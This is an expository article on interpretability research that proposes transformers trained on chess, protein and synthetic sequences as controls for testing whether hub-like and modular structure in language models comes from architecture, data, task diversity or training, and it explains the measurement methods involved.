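# Transformers trained on non-linguistic sequences as controls for architecture-driven internal structure

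## The claim to be tested and its rival explanations

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and estimates which symbol belongs at a given position. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series are transformers trained on text. The same design also works on sequences that contain no language, such as chess moves, the amino acids of a protein, or the notes of a piano piece. In 2026 two research groups reported that the internal organisation of large language models resembles, in outline, one that many neuroscientists ascribe to the human brain. Training on language is one possible explanation. But if a transformer trained only on chess games had the same organisation, language could hardly be the reason.

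### How a transformer processes a sequence

Researchers call the symbols tokens. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can take in or predict. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of a word. In a chess model it may be a move, and in a protein model an amino acid.

Most language models learn by next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An optimiser, usually a variant of gradient descent, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In masked-token prediction, the training procedure instead hides some tokens in a sequence, and the model predicts them from the context on both sides. Many protein models learn this way, so a protein model may differ from a language model in its training objective as well as its data.

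Each position in the sequence has a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, this vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns it into scores for the next token. In between, attention brings information from other positions to the current one, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Each MLP layer has thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream by adding a vector to it. Attention and MLP layers both add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so a result that layer 10 writes remains available to layer 30 unless something in between cancels it.

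### Two findings, one claim

A hub is a set of internal representations that many parts of a network write to and read from. A module is a group of units whose computations matter for one family of tasks and little for others. A network could have either without the other.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence for a hub in July 2026. They found that Claude contains a small set of representations, each linked to a word the model could say, and that later layers read these representations unusually widely and multi-step reasoning depends on them. In August, Han, Andreas and colleagues reported evidence for modules in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They found that tasks within one domain (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning or physical reasoning) rely on overlapping neurons, while tasks from different domains rely on largely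 distinct ones.

Together these results suggest a picture like that of global workspace theory, an account of consciousness on which specialised brain systems work in parallel and share selected results through a common medium. Neither paper establishes that picture for language models. Gurnee and colleagues state that they have no evidence that the processing outside their hub consists of encapsulated modules. Anthropic published a set of invited responses with their paper, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In it, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise the same issue. They suggest that a language model may be made up of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they connect, in which case it is unclear what sending information to "all modules" would mean.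 Han and colleagues leave the question of how their groups of neurons pass information to one another to future work.

The two teams also studied different models. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Han and colleagues used six models with public weights. So the combined claim is an inference from two separate results, which may well have different causes.

### Architecture

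The residual stream is the obvious candidate explanation for the hub. Every layer reads the same vector, so a model with a common format can write an intermediate result once and use it in many places. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason to expect a hub. Some trace of this structure may exist even before training. Because layers add to the stream, part of any early input passes straight through to the output, so some directions will favour some tokens even when the weights are random.

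Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a fuller argument from first principles in his part of the commentary. The natural way to solve a problem like (3 + 4) × 2 is to compute an intermediate value, seven, that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Layers communicate through the residual stream, so the seven has to be somewhere in it. If networks represent concepts as directions in that vector space, which is a common working assumption, there will be a direction for seven.

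So far this gives the model a working memory but not a hub, because each computation could still use its own directions. Nanda next argues that when a model processes the name Michael Jordan, its MLP layers retrieve much of what training stored about him, including basketball and Chicago, before the text indicates which fact will be needed. Many later computations might use "basketball", and they should work equally well for any other basketball player, so one consistent direction for the concept serves them all. Nanda compares this to well-organised code, in which the parts communicate through clear interfaces.

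He claims only that it would be efficient for a model to work this way, not that it has to. He also allows for an exception. If only one circuit reads "basketball", and only when one other circuit has produced it, the two may use a private direction. This exception matters here because, although the residual stream makes sharing possible, how much sharing helps depends on how many computations produce and use the same result, which depends on the model's task.

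Nanda remarks that his argument for consistent directions doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary either. It still works if we replace "basketball" with "White's king is in check", because that fact affects which moves are legal, which pieces could block the attack and whether the game is about to end.

Architecture explains modules much less well. Han and colleagues note that standard networks have no built-in modularity, unlike mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Any neuron in a standard MLP layer could in principle contribute to any task.

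### Task diversity

Task diversity is the number of different kinds of computation that the training data require of a model. If Nanda is right about when sharing is useful, task diversity should be the reason representations form in the hub. Work by Gurnee and colleagues supports this view. They found that the hub in Claude seems to matter when the model must pass an intermediate result to whichever computation the context requires, while routine processing largely bypasses it. When they replaced the hub's representation of "Spanish" with "French", the model misnamed the language of a passage but continued writing in Spanish. A network that did only routine processing might therefore make little use of a hub.

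The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of global workspace theory, put the idea in its most general form. They suggest that the workspace may be a "universal computational solution" to flexible processing, which brains and artificial networks both arrive at when they have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing. Language isn't essential to this account, since Dehaene and Naccache attribute a workspace to other animals as well. A chess transformer could have to chain steps and reuse intermediate results, but it isn't asked to report on anything.

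However, the comparison between Claude and the brain is weaker evidence for convergence than it looks. Bats and birds evolved wings separately, but Claude learned from text written by people, who, according to this theory, already have a workspace. Some of the resemblance could therefore come from the training data. A network trained on protein sequences would be a more independent case.

The argument from diversity explains modules as a way to reduce interference. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting a word near the end of a detective novel. The model may need deduction to narrow the list of suspects, social reasoning to attribute a motive, and physical reasoning to decide whether a bullet could have come through the window, all while parsing the sentence. If the same neurons did all of this at once, their codes for the different tasks would interfere with one another. Learning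 would also cause interference, because an update that improves the model's arithmetic would disturb whatever else the same neurons do. Separate groups of neurons reduce both kinds of interference.

Han and colleagues cite two older studies that found specialisation outside language models. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, on both faces and objects, and the networks split into two specialised parts. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained simple recurrent networks on many tasks and found subsets of neurons that were active in only one of them. Neither experiment used a transformer or a corpus of text, so some degree of specialisation needs neither. But separating faces from objects is very different from separating four domains of human cognition, and that finer pattern might still need something more.

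Task diversity should therefore enlarge the hub when tasks use the same intermediate results, and sharpen the modules when tasks would disrupt each other. One effect can occur without the other. For example, a model trained on fifty tasks with nothing in common might have clearly separated modules and little or no hub.

### The statistics of natural language

The internal structure could still come from language, because text has properties that many other sequences lack. Writers often name their intermediate steps. A passage that starts with champagne and ends in Paris will probably mention France on the way, so a direction that promotes the word "France" helps prediction across many documents. Text is also sorted by subject. Sums and family quarrels appear in different documents and use different words. Groups of neurons that look like reasoning modules might therefore be responding to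 subject matter.

Han and colleagues use GPT-2, a much older and weaker language model, to check the worry about subject matter. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of social and physical words, yet it showed only a broad division between language and everything else, without the finer separation among kinds of reasoning. This counts against the simplest version of the worry and suggests that a transformer trained on English doesn't automatically develop the full set of modules. But the method looks for the neurons behind correct answers, so it won't find much in GPT-2, which couldn't solve the reasoning tasks.

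The hub in Claude consists of word-like representations, but this doesn't show that language caused the hub to form. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the hub is verbal because a language model can only produce tokens, which makes a format close to the vocabulary convenient. They predict that language models able to generate images could develop a visual component. By the same reasoning, a chess model would have a hub made of moves. The vocabulary may therefore determine what the hub contains even if something else causes it to form.

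### Objective, optimiser and scale

The last candidate is the training process. Nanda observes that a shared format poses a coordination problem, because any direction could represent "basketball" but every circuit has to use the same one. On a single training example, the update reinforces a somewhat arbitrary direction in the few circuits involved. But the direction that leads the model to output "basketball" is at least slightly useful in many examples, so its contributions add up while the others cancel. If this is correct, gradient descent on a prediction objective produces the common format, and should do so as readily for game moves or musical notes as for words. Nanda presents this as a hypothesis and grants that things could have turned out differently.

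Gurnee and colleagues also found the hub in a base model, which has been trained on next-token prediction but not further trained to act as an assistant. Assistant training therefore can't be the sole cause. They don't know how early in training the hub appears or how it changes with model size.

Differences in model size can confound comparisons between domains. The models in which Han and colleagues found modules have between 24 and 123 billion parameters, and a transformer trained on chess for research is likely to be far smaller. If it lacks modules, the reason could be its training data or its size.

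### What a control can separate

A control model differs from a language model in a chosen respect, and researchers examine it with the same measures. Here they keep the architecture and change the data. If a transformer trained on chess has a hub, a hub doesn't require natural language. If it has none, the result is harder to interpret, because chess differs from text in several ways. It probably requires fewer kinds of computation, and its vocabulary is much smaller.

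Two further models help with this. An untrained baseline has the same architecture with random weights. A synthetic multi-task model learns from artificial sequences, which researchers can design to vary the number of tasks while holding the rest fixed. The table shows what to expect in each model if a single explanation were entirely correct. Architecture has two rows because the structure could exist before any training or, more plausibly, a transformer could develop it under almost any training.

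| If the cause is… | Untrained transformer | Chess model | Protein model | Synthetic multi-task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, before training | Hub or modules already measurable | Both, much as in the untrained model | Both, much as in the untrained model | Both, whatever the number of tasks |
| Architecture, given any training | Neither | Both | Both, under either training objective | Both, whatever the number of tasks |
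| Natural-language statistics | Neither | Neither, or only traces | Neither, unless proteins share the relevant statistics | Neither, unless the designer copies those statistics |
| Task diversity | Neither | A small hub for facts about the position; weak modules | Depends on how many distinct computations proteins require | Hub grows with shared intermediate results, modules with conflict between tasks |
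| Objective, optimiser and scale | Neither | Both, if the objective matches and the model is large enough | Both with next-token training; possibly different with masked tokens | Both in large models, little in small ones, at any number of tasks |

The explanations can be true together. Nanda's argument combines three of them: a common stream, many uses for the same result, and an optimiser that settles on one format. A mixed outcome, such as a hub in every model but modules only in the synthetic one, would not be surprising.

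It will also be hard to distinguish the second row from the last by changing only the training data, since both predict a hub in nearly any large, well-trained transformer. Distinguishing them requires keeping the text and changing the network. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) does this. It takes the measure that Gurnee and colleagues used to find the hub and applies it to language models that run their residual stream through the same layers several times.

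## Measuring separate modules

To test for modules, researchers first find the neurons that matter for each task, then check whether tasks of one kind share neurons that matter little for other tasks. Han and colleagues did this in six large language models with 46 tasks: eight on language, twenty on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning.

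### From paired prompts to neurons

Each task is a set of minimal pairs. The two prompts in a pair differ in one respect, which changes the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". In an arithmetic task, 86 + 15 becomes 86 + 16. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it answered both prompts correctly. They left a task out for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

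Pairing removes much of what the researchers don't want to measure. A neuron that responds to the word "table", or to English prose in general, activates about equally on both prompts, so it drops out of the comparison.

The direct way to measure a neuron's importance would be to run the model on the original prompt, swap in that neuron's activation from the alternative prompt, and see how far the answer shifts. These models have more than a million neurons, so this would take more than a million runs per pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

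attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient of the logit difference

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. Here the logit difference is the score for "are" minus the score for "is", and the gradient is how much that difference would change per unit of extra activation in the neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the plural prompt and 0.5 on the singular one, with a gradient of 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which estimates how much the neuron adds to the model's preference for "are". A neuron that distinguishes "keys" from "key" but has no effect on the verb has a gradient near zero, so its attribution is also near zero.

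Han and colleagues computed these scores at the last token before the answer and summed them over all pairs in a task. The estimate is a linear approximation of each neuron's effect, so it can be wrong when a small change in activation doesn't predict the effect of a large one. It also omits the effects of neurons at earlier positions in the prompt.

### Overlap and its chance level

For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest positive scores. They compared every pair of tasks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If one task's set contains neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another's contains 3, 4, 5 and 6, the sets share two of six distinct neurons, so the index is 33%, even though half of each set is shared.

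The smallest of the six models, Mistral-Small-24B, has 1,310,720 MLP neurons, so the set for each task contains 1,311. If two sets were chosen at random, each neuron in the first would have a one in a thousand chance of being in the second. The two sets would share about 1.3 of roughly 2,621 distinct neurons, an overlap of 0.05%. More generally, when each set contains a fraction p of the neurons, the overlap expected by chance is about p / (2 − p).

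Averaged over the six models, the overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In Mistral-Small, the figures were 11.1% and 3.2%, or about 262 and 81 shared neurons.

Both numbers are far above chance. Tasks from different domains share about sixty times as many neurons as random selection would produce, so the modules are distinct only in the sense that tasks within a domain share even more. The 0.05% baseline is too low because it assumes that any neuron could be selected, while most of the selected neurons are in the middle and late layers. But even if every task drew its neurons from the same fifth of the network, chance overlap would only rise to 0.25%. Some neurons must either perform functions used in several domains or respond to almost any change in a prompt.

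Han and colleagues tested the difference between the two averages by shuffling the domain labels of the tasks 10,000 times. The probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance was below 0.0001. This shows that overlap follows the domain labels, but not that the domains are separate.

The ratio also depends on the cutoff. When the researchers selected the top 5% of neurons instead, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio fell from 4.3 to 1.4. They point out that larger sets drawn from a finite pool are bound to overlap more, but this explains little of the fall, since the chance level at 5% is only 2.6%. The most influential neurons seem to be specialised, while a much larger group of less influential neurons seems to be mostly shared.

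A small percentage cutoff selects few neurons in a small control model. In GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, the top 0.1% is 37 neurons, and a handful of them can change the result. A comparison between models should therefore report results at several cutoffs.

The researchers also checked whether the four domains would emerge from the overlaps alone. They linked each task to the five tasks it overlapped with most, then merged tasks into larger groups until four remained. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the original domains was 0.78, where 1 means the groupings are identical and about 0 means they agree no more than chance. Because the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance, this is evidence about which tasks belong together, not about how many modules there are.

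### Ablation

Attribution patching only estimates neurons' effects, so Han and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. They selected the top neurons for one task, then ran the model on another task while replacing those neurons' activations with their values on the second task's alternative prompt. For instance, the model might have to solve 86 + 15 while the neurons selected for subject-verb agreement have the activations they would have for 86 + 16. If the model gets the sum wrong, addition depends on some of the neurons that matter for agreement.

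Across all 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the results by domain. The last column is the damage that a domain's neurons do to tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
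|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs because it has so many tasks, and it also has the largest effects. Weighting each domain equally would reduce the average within-domain drop from 25.9 points to 19.1. Language is the most clearly separate domain. The case for a social module is the weakest, because its ablation effect is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant.

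The size of the drop also depends on the type of ablation. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing activations with those from the alternative prompt lowered scores on formal tasks by 32.9 points, but setting the same neurons to zero lowered them by only 6.2. Replacement supplies evidence for the wrong answer, whereas zeroing only removes evidence for the right one, and the model can often answer correctly without that evidence. The difference between domains appeared with both methods, so it is more reliable than any particular percentage.

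### What the controls exclude

GPT-2 small separated only language from everything else, which is the main evidence that the prompts and procedure don't produce four groups in every transformer. It got both prompts right on 77% of language pairs but only 3% to 9% of pairs in the reasoning domains, usually because it ranked the same continuation higher for both prompts. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the difference was only borderline significant.

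However, the six large models reason better than GPT-2 and probably also represent the subject matter of a prompt in more detail. The comparison can't show which of these differences produces the finer grouping.

Han and colleagues tested subject matter more directly by grouping the tasks according to the similarity of their prompts. They used four measures of similarity, from counts of shared words to SBERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. SBERT came closest to recovering the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, about half the score from grouping tasks by neuron overlap. Among tasks whose prompts were equally similar, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap with every measure, although the standardised effect was 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three.

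Shared vocabulary therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. Arithmetic also supports this, since problems written in digits and in words draw on the same neurons despite sharing few tokens. However, the drop with SBERT suggests that meaning accounts for part of the effect, and a large language model's own representation of meaning is probably richer than SBERT's. A stronger test would separate subject from computation, for example by putting a subtraction problem inside a story about a family quarrel and checking whether solving it depends on the formal or the social neurons.

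### Where the four domains come from

The domains correspond to four networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain, so the researchers couldn't adjust the categories to fit the models. This correspondence also makes the comparison with the brain possible. But many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner, and Han and colleagues describe their assignments of tasks to domains as well-motivated hypotheses.

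Starting from human categories also limits what the test can find. A language model might have a module for copying names from earlier in a text, or for closing brackets, and a set of tasks chosen to cover four domains of human cognition would miss it. Clustering doesn't fix this, because it only regroups tasks already in the set. For chess and protein models, there is no corresponding list of brain networks, so researchers need another way to choose task families.

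### Groups from a graph

Graph methods can look for modules without task families. They treat units as nodes, connect them with weighted edges, and look for groups whose units connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. The modularity score, a standard measure in network science, is the share of edge weight that falls inside groups minus the share expected if the connections were random but each node kept its total weight. If a network has two equally connected groups and 80% of its edge weight falls inside them, the score is 0.3, because random connections would put 50% there.

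Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a related score, the normalised cut. For each group, they divided the weight of the edges leaving it by the total edge weight attached to its nodes, then added up the results. Lower values mean cleaner groups. In the example above, each group scores 0.2, for a total of 0.4. Finding the best grouping is computationally infeasible for a large network, so they used spectral clustering, which finds an approximate solution from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph.

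The study treated image classifiers as graphs, with neurons as nodes and the sizes of the learned weights as edges. It compared each trained network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer, because uneven weights alone can produce groups. Most trained networks divided into groups more cleanly than randomly initialised ones, but not always more cleanly than their own shuffled copies. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made clean groups more likely in the simple MLPs. A language model and a control trained with different amounts of dropout could therefore differ in modularity because of the dropout rather than their data.

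It isn't obvious how to apply this approach to transformers. Filan and colleagues connected only neurons in adjacent layers, whereas a transformer neuron can affect any later layer through the residual stream. We also can't tell from the weights what a group of neurons does.

A more recent approach builds the graph from neurons' effects on predictions. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and used gradients to find the five most important neurons in each layer for each prompt. They connected neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then divided the graph into communities.

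A community passed the tests on a new prompt if removing it substantially changed the prediction and if keeping it while removing almost all other MLP neurons in the same layers largely preserved the prediction. At least one community passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled communities.

These communities are much smaller than the four domains. One group of six neurons favours words that start with a vowel after "an". A language model classified a large sample of the communities, assigning 42.3% to common phrases and only 3.7% to retrieval and computation. This doesn't contradict the results of Han and colleagues, since predicting the next token in most ordinary text doesn't require deduction or inferring what someone is thinking. But it suggests that a "reasoning module" may be a loose collection of smaller mechanisms, and that the number of modules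 depends on the scale of the analysis.

Shilov and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to the choice of text and the setting that controls group size. Each run of the algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one group, whatever the network is like, so getting separate groups isn't itself a finding. For a control model, the useful comparison is between the number of predictions its groups explain and the number that shuffled groups explain.

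### Single neurons or rotated directions

Everything so far treats the single neuron as the basic unit, but a network can keep two computations separate without giving each its own neurons. For example, two neurons might have activations a + b and a − b, where one task depends on a and another depends on b. Both neurons matter for both tasks, so the Jaccard overlap is 100%, and removing either neuron damages both tasks. But half the sum of the activations is a and half the difference is b, so a researcher who works with those two directions can remove one quantity and leave the other intact.

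In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tried to separate two functions first by sorting single units into groups, then by rotating the whole activation space, and finally by applying a general invertible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. Their score is the smaller of the two intended accuracy drops under ablation minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with a floor of zero.

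Two tasks that share no computation were compared in recurrent networks trained on several tasks. With the tanh activation function, the score was 0.00 for single units, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. With softplus, single units scored 0.59. A researcher who looked only at single units would have called the softplus networks modular and the tanh networks not modular, although both had learned the same tasks.

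The flexibility of the learned maps alone doesn't seem to create modules. Saha and colleagues checked this on another recurrent task, where the learned maps scored 0.26 on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored less than 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled targets scored 0.01. The method also found almost no separation between tasks that share their core computation. Any comparison between a language model and a control should include the same checks, because a flexible enough map could separate anything.

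Their evidence from transformers is less direct. In GPT-2 XL, a general linear map separated grammatical structure from meaning well, but sorting single coordinates did not. The researchers measured separation by checking which sentences ended up close together, and did not test whether removing one part damaged the model's behaviour. The result shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not whether the model uses them separately.

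They also worked with the output of a late layer, averaged over the sentence, whereas Han and colleagues studied neurons inside MLP layers. The activation function there acts on each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special status that residual stream coordinates mostly lack. According to Shilov and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that, for subject-verb agreement, circuits of MLP neurons can be as small and accurate as circuits built with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a model's activity using a few features out of many. Neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start in language models, but a chess model that fails the neuron test might still pass after its activations are rotated.

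Jaccard overlap can also miss sharing between tasks. Two tasks can use entirely different neurons that add the same vector to the residual stream. Their overlap would be zero, so the tasks would look like separate modules even though later layers receive the same signal from both. Detecting this sharing requires a measure of directions in the residual stream.

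## Measuring a shared hub

The residual stream contains too many directions to test one by one, so a search for a hub needs a way to pick candidates. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every token in Claude's vocabulary, it finds the direction that on average most promotes that token, either immediately or later in the text. They then tested whether the rest of the network processes these directions differently from others.

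### Deriving the J-lens

Suppose we add a small vector to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers carry this change to the final-layer stream at position t and the positions after it. For a small enough change, this relationship is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final layer per unit change in one coordinate of layer ℓ.

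A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general disposition to output a word, and the particular use that this prompt makes of the concept. To isolate the general disposition, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over starting positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

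Here h is the residual stream, and J_ℓ is a square matrix, one for each layer. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final-layer stream into token scores, so each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is that token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding, and rank the tokens by score.

A two-dimensional example shows what the Jacobian adds. Suppose layer 20 stores "France" along the first axis, the later layers swap the two axes, and the unembedding row for "France" is (0, 1). An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to layer 20. It misses "France" because it reads only the second axis. The J-lens multiplies (0, 1) by the Jacobian, which here is the matrix that swaps the axes, and gets (1, 0), the direction in which layer 20 stores "France".

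The J-lens can reveal concepts that the model computes but doesn't output. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider vector with the ant vector and left the rest of the activation alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, replacing the intermediate concept with a random alternative from the same category produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

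### The J-space

Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the whole stream. Any activation is therefore some combination of them, even one that has nothing to do with words. To get a narrower set, Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space as the set of points that combine only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. Each choice of 25 vectors defines a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space.

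The J-space component never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but the model's reports depend on it. In one experiment, Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers represented each item by the average activation it produced in a separate prompt, and split that vector into its J-space component, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space components of two items brought the new item into the top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped the remainders, rescaled to the same length.

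The J-space has this role only in part of the network. With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, readouts are mostly noise before about layer 38, and after about layer 92 they become predictions of the next token. The early layers could still contain concepts in a form that the lens can't read. Several statistics mark the start of the middle band. Kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest, rises there, and so does the tendency of the top token to stay the same from one position to the next. A study of a control model has to find the model's middle band before measuring anything else, because an average over all layers could hide a hub.

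### One direction, many uses

The most direct evidence for a hub comes from giving different computations the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts about France's capital, main language, and continent. In each prompt they replaced the J-lens vector for France with the one for China, and the model answered each one as if it were about China. If each computation had its own direction for the country, a single replacement couldn't have changed every answer to the correct one for China.

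The full test had 192 trials covering countries, months, animals and numbers, with four questions for each category. The new answer ranked first in 76 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of the 48 country trials and none of the 48 number trials. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the hub, or its working representation of "four" may point in a different direction from the J-lens vector for the word. Either way, the evidence is strong for some kinds of content and absent for others, so "Claude has a hub" is too coarse a description.

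Swap tests need questions with known answers, so Gurnee and colleagues also measured how the model's weights respond to J-lens vectors, which they could do for thousands of tokens at once.

### MLP gain

Gurnee and colleagues measure MLP gain by passing a direction of length 1 through the next MLP layer and dividing the length of the output by the median for random directions. A gain of 1 means that the layer amplifies the direction no more than a typical random one. The gain of J-lens vectors is near 1 in the early layers, rises to about 10 in the middle band and falls again near the end. For comparison, the directions that individual neurons in the preceding MLP layer write to the stream have a gain near 1 at every depth.

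A few strongly connected neurons could produce a high gain, so a high gain alone doesn't mean that many neurons read a direction. The researchers therefore took an equal number of J-lens vectors and neuron directions and found which one each neuron's weights matched best. The best match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60–65% in the middle band, compared with 50% for an even split. The change with depth is clear but much less dramatic than a tenfold gain. The gain is also an approximation, since an MLP layer never receives one direction in isolation in normal use.

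Sparse autoencoder features are another comparison, since they don't have to correspond to tokens. Gurnee and colleagues sorted the features by the kurtosis of their J-lens readouts, which is high when a feature promotes a few tokens much more than all others. The top 1% had the highest gain, and the bottom half had a gain close to that of random directions. In the early part of the middle band, the top features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers think these features may be closer to the true hub than vectors that each have to match a single token.

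When neurons were matched to six equal-sized groups of features, the group with the highest kurtosis was the best match for up to 42% of neurons on the input side and the group with the lowest kurtosis for 6%, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Input connections to the high-kurtosis group were most common early in the middle band, and output connections were most common late in it. The network therefore seems to read widely from the hub as soon as it forms and write to it most near the end of the band.

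### Broadcast heads

Later positions can use a hub representation only if an attention head carries it to them. Each head has a weight matrix that determines what it writes at one position when it attends to another. Gurnee and colleagues used these matrices to compute two scores for each head.

The first score is again gain, the average length of the head's output for J-lens vectors relative to random directions. The second, label preservation, measures how faithfully the head copies each vector. The France vector scores 1 if the head's output for it is closer to France than to any other J-lens vector, and 1/4 if three others are closer. The researchers average these scores over the vectors and compare the result with the same statistic for random directions, so that a head that copies everything gets no credit. They then judge each head by the worse of its rankings on the two scores, and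 call the best 1% in the middle band the broadcast heads.

Any collection of directions has a best 1% of heads, so the researchers repeated the selection for several other collections. One contained the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves every length and angle among them but changes how they line up with the model's weights. Others contained neuron output directions and groups of autoencoder features. The heads selected for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for any other collection. Among the feature groups, the one with the highest kurtosis had the highest-scoring heads.

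The researchers then set the output of the broadcast heads to zero. At each position, they recorded the top 25 tokens in the J-lens before the ablation and measured the fraction that remained in the top 25 afterwards. In the most affected layers, this fraction was 0.67, compared with 0.86 when they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The ablation therefore changes the contents of the J-space much more than it changes ordinary text prediction.

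Removing the broadcast heads had a larger effect on a task that requires the model to retrieve something from an earlier position. The researchers added a concept's J-lens vector to the activations on the user's message and later asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude named the concept on 54% of trials with all its heads intact and on 9% without the broadcast heads, while removing random heads didn't lower the rate. The broadcast heads seem to carry hub contents to the positions where the model uses them for a report. But the researchers didn't remove the heads that best serve another collection of directions, and those might matter just as much for other tasks.

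### Capacity

Global workspace theory requires a workspace to have limited capacity. A hub needn't have a limit, but finding one would be a reason to think that the shared representations belong to one system. Gurnee and colleagues estimated the number of active J-lens vectors by adding them one at a time to a reconstruction of the activation until another vector improved it no more than a random direction would. The typical number in the middle band was about 25.

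Since several vectors can describe one idea, the researchers also gave Claude lists of 80 words and counted how many appeared in the top 25 of the J-lens at each comma. With unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present, or one or two in any single layer, and older ones dropped out. With words from one category, such as animals, almost all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words Claude hadn't read yet. When the list moved on to a new category, the old one disappeared within a few words. Claude seems to represent the category through its members rather than storing the list.

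The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Dehaene and Naccache suggest in their commentary that redundancy among tokens inflates the figure of 25. Butlin and co-authors point out that the J-lens misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, which would make the true number larger. Measured capacity therefore depends heavily on the vocabulary, so a count from a model with a few dozen tokens wouldn't be directly comparable with Claude's.

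### Selection for influence

The J-lens selects each direction for its average effect on the model's output. A direction can affect the output only if it passes through or influences the layers in between, so some of the wide influence of J-lens vectors may follow from this selection. Butlin and his co-authors raise this objection to the evidence for broadcast, and note that the vectors might have large effects by quite different routes and have nothing else in common.

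The paper's comparisons only partly answer this objection. The random directions and neuron outputs were not selected for their influence, so their low gain is what the objection predicts. The rotated vectors rule out explanations based on how the J-lens vectors are arranged relative to one another, for example that they all lie close to a small subspace, which would make them easier for one head to copy. But the rotation also turns the vectors away from the directions that later layers respond to, so they lose the influence for which the J-lens selected the originals.

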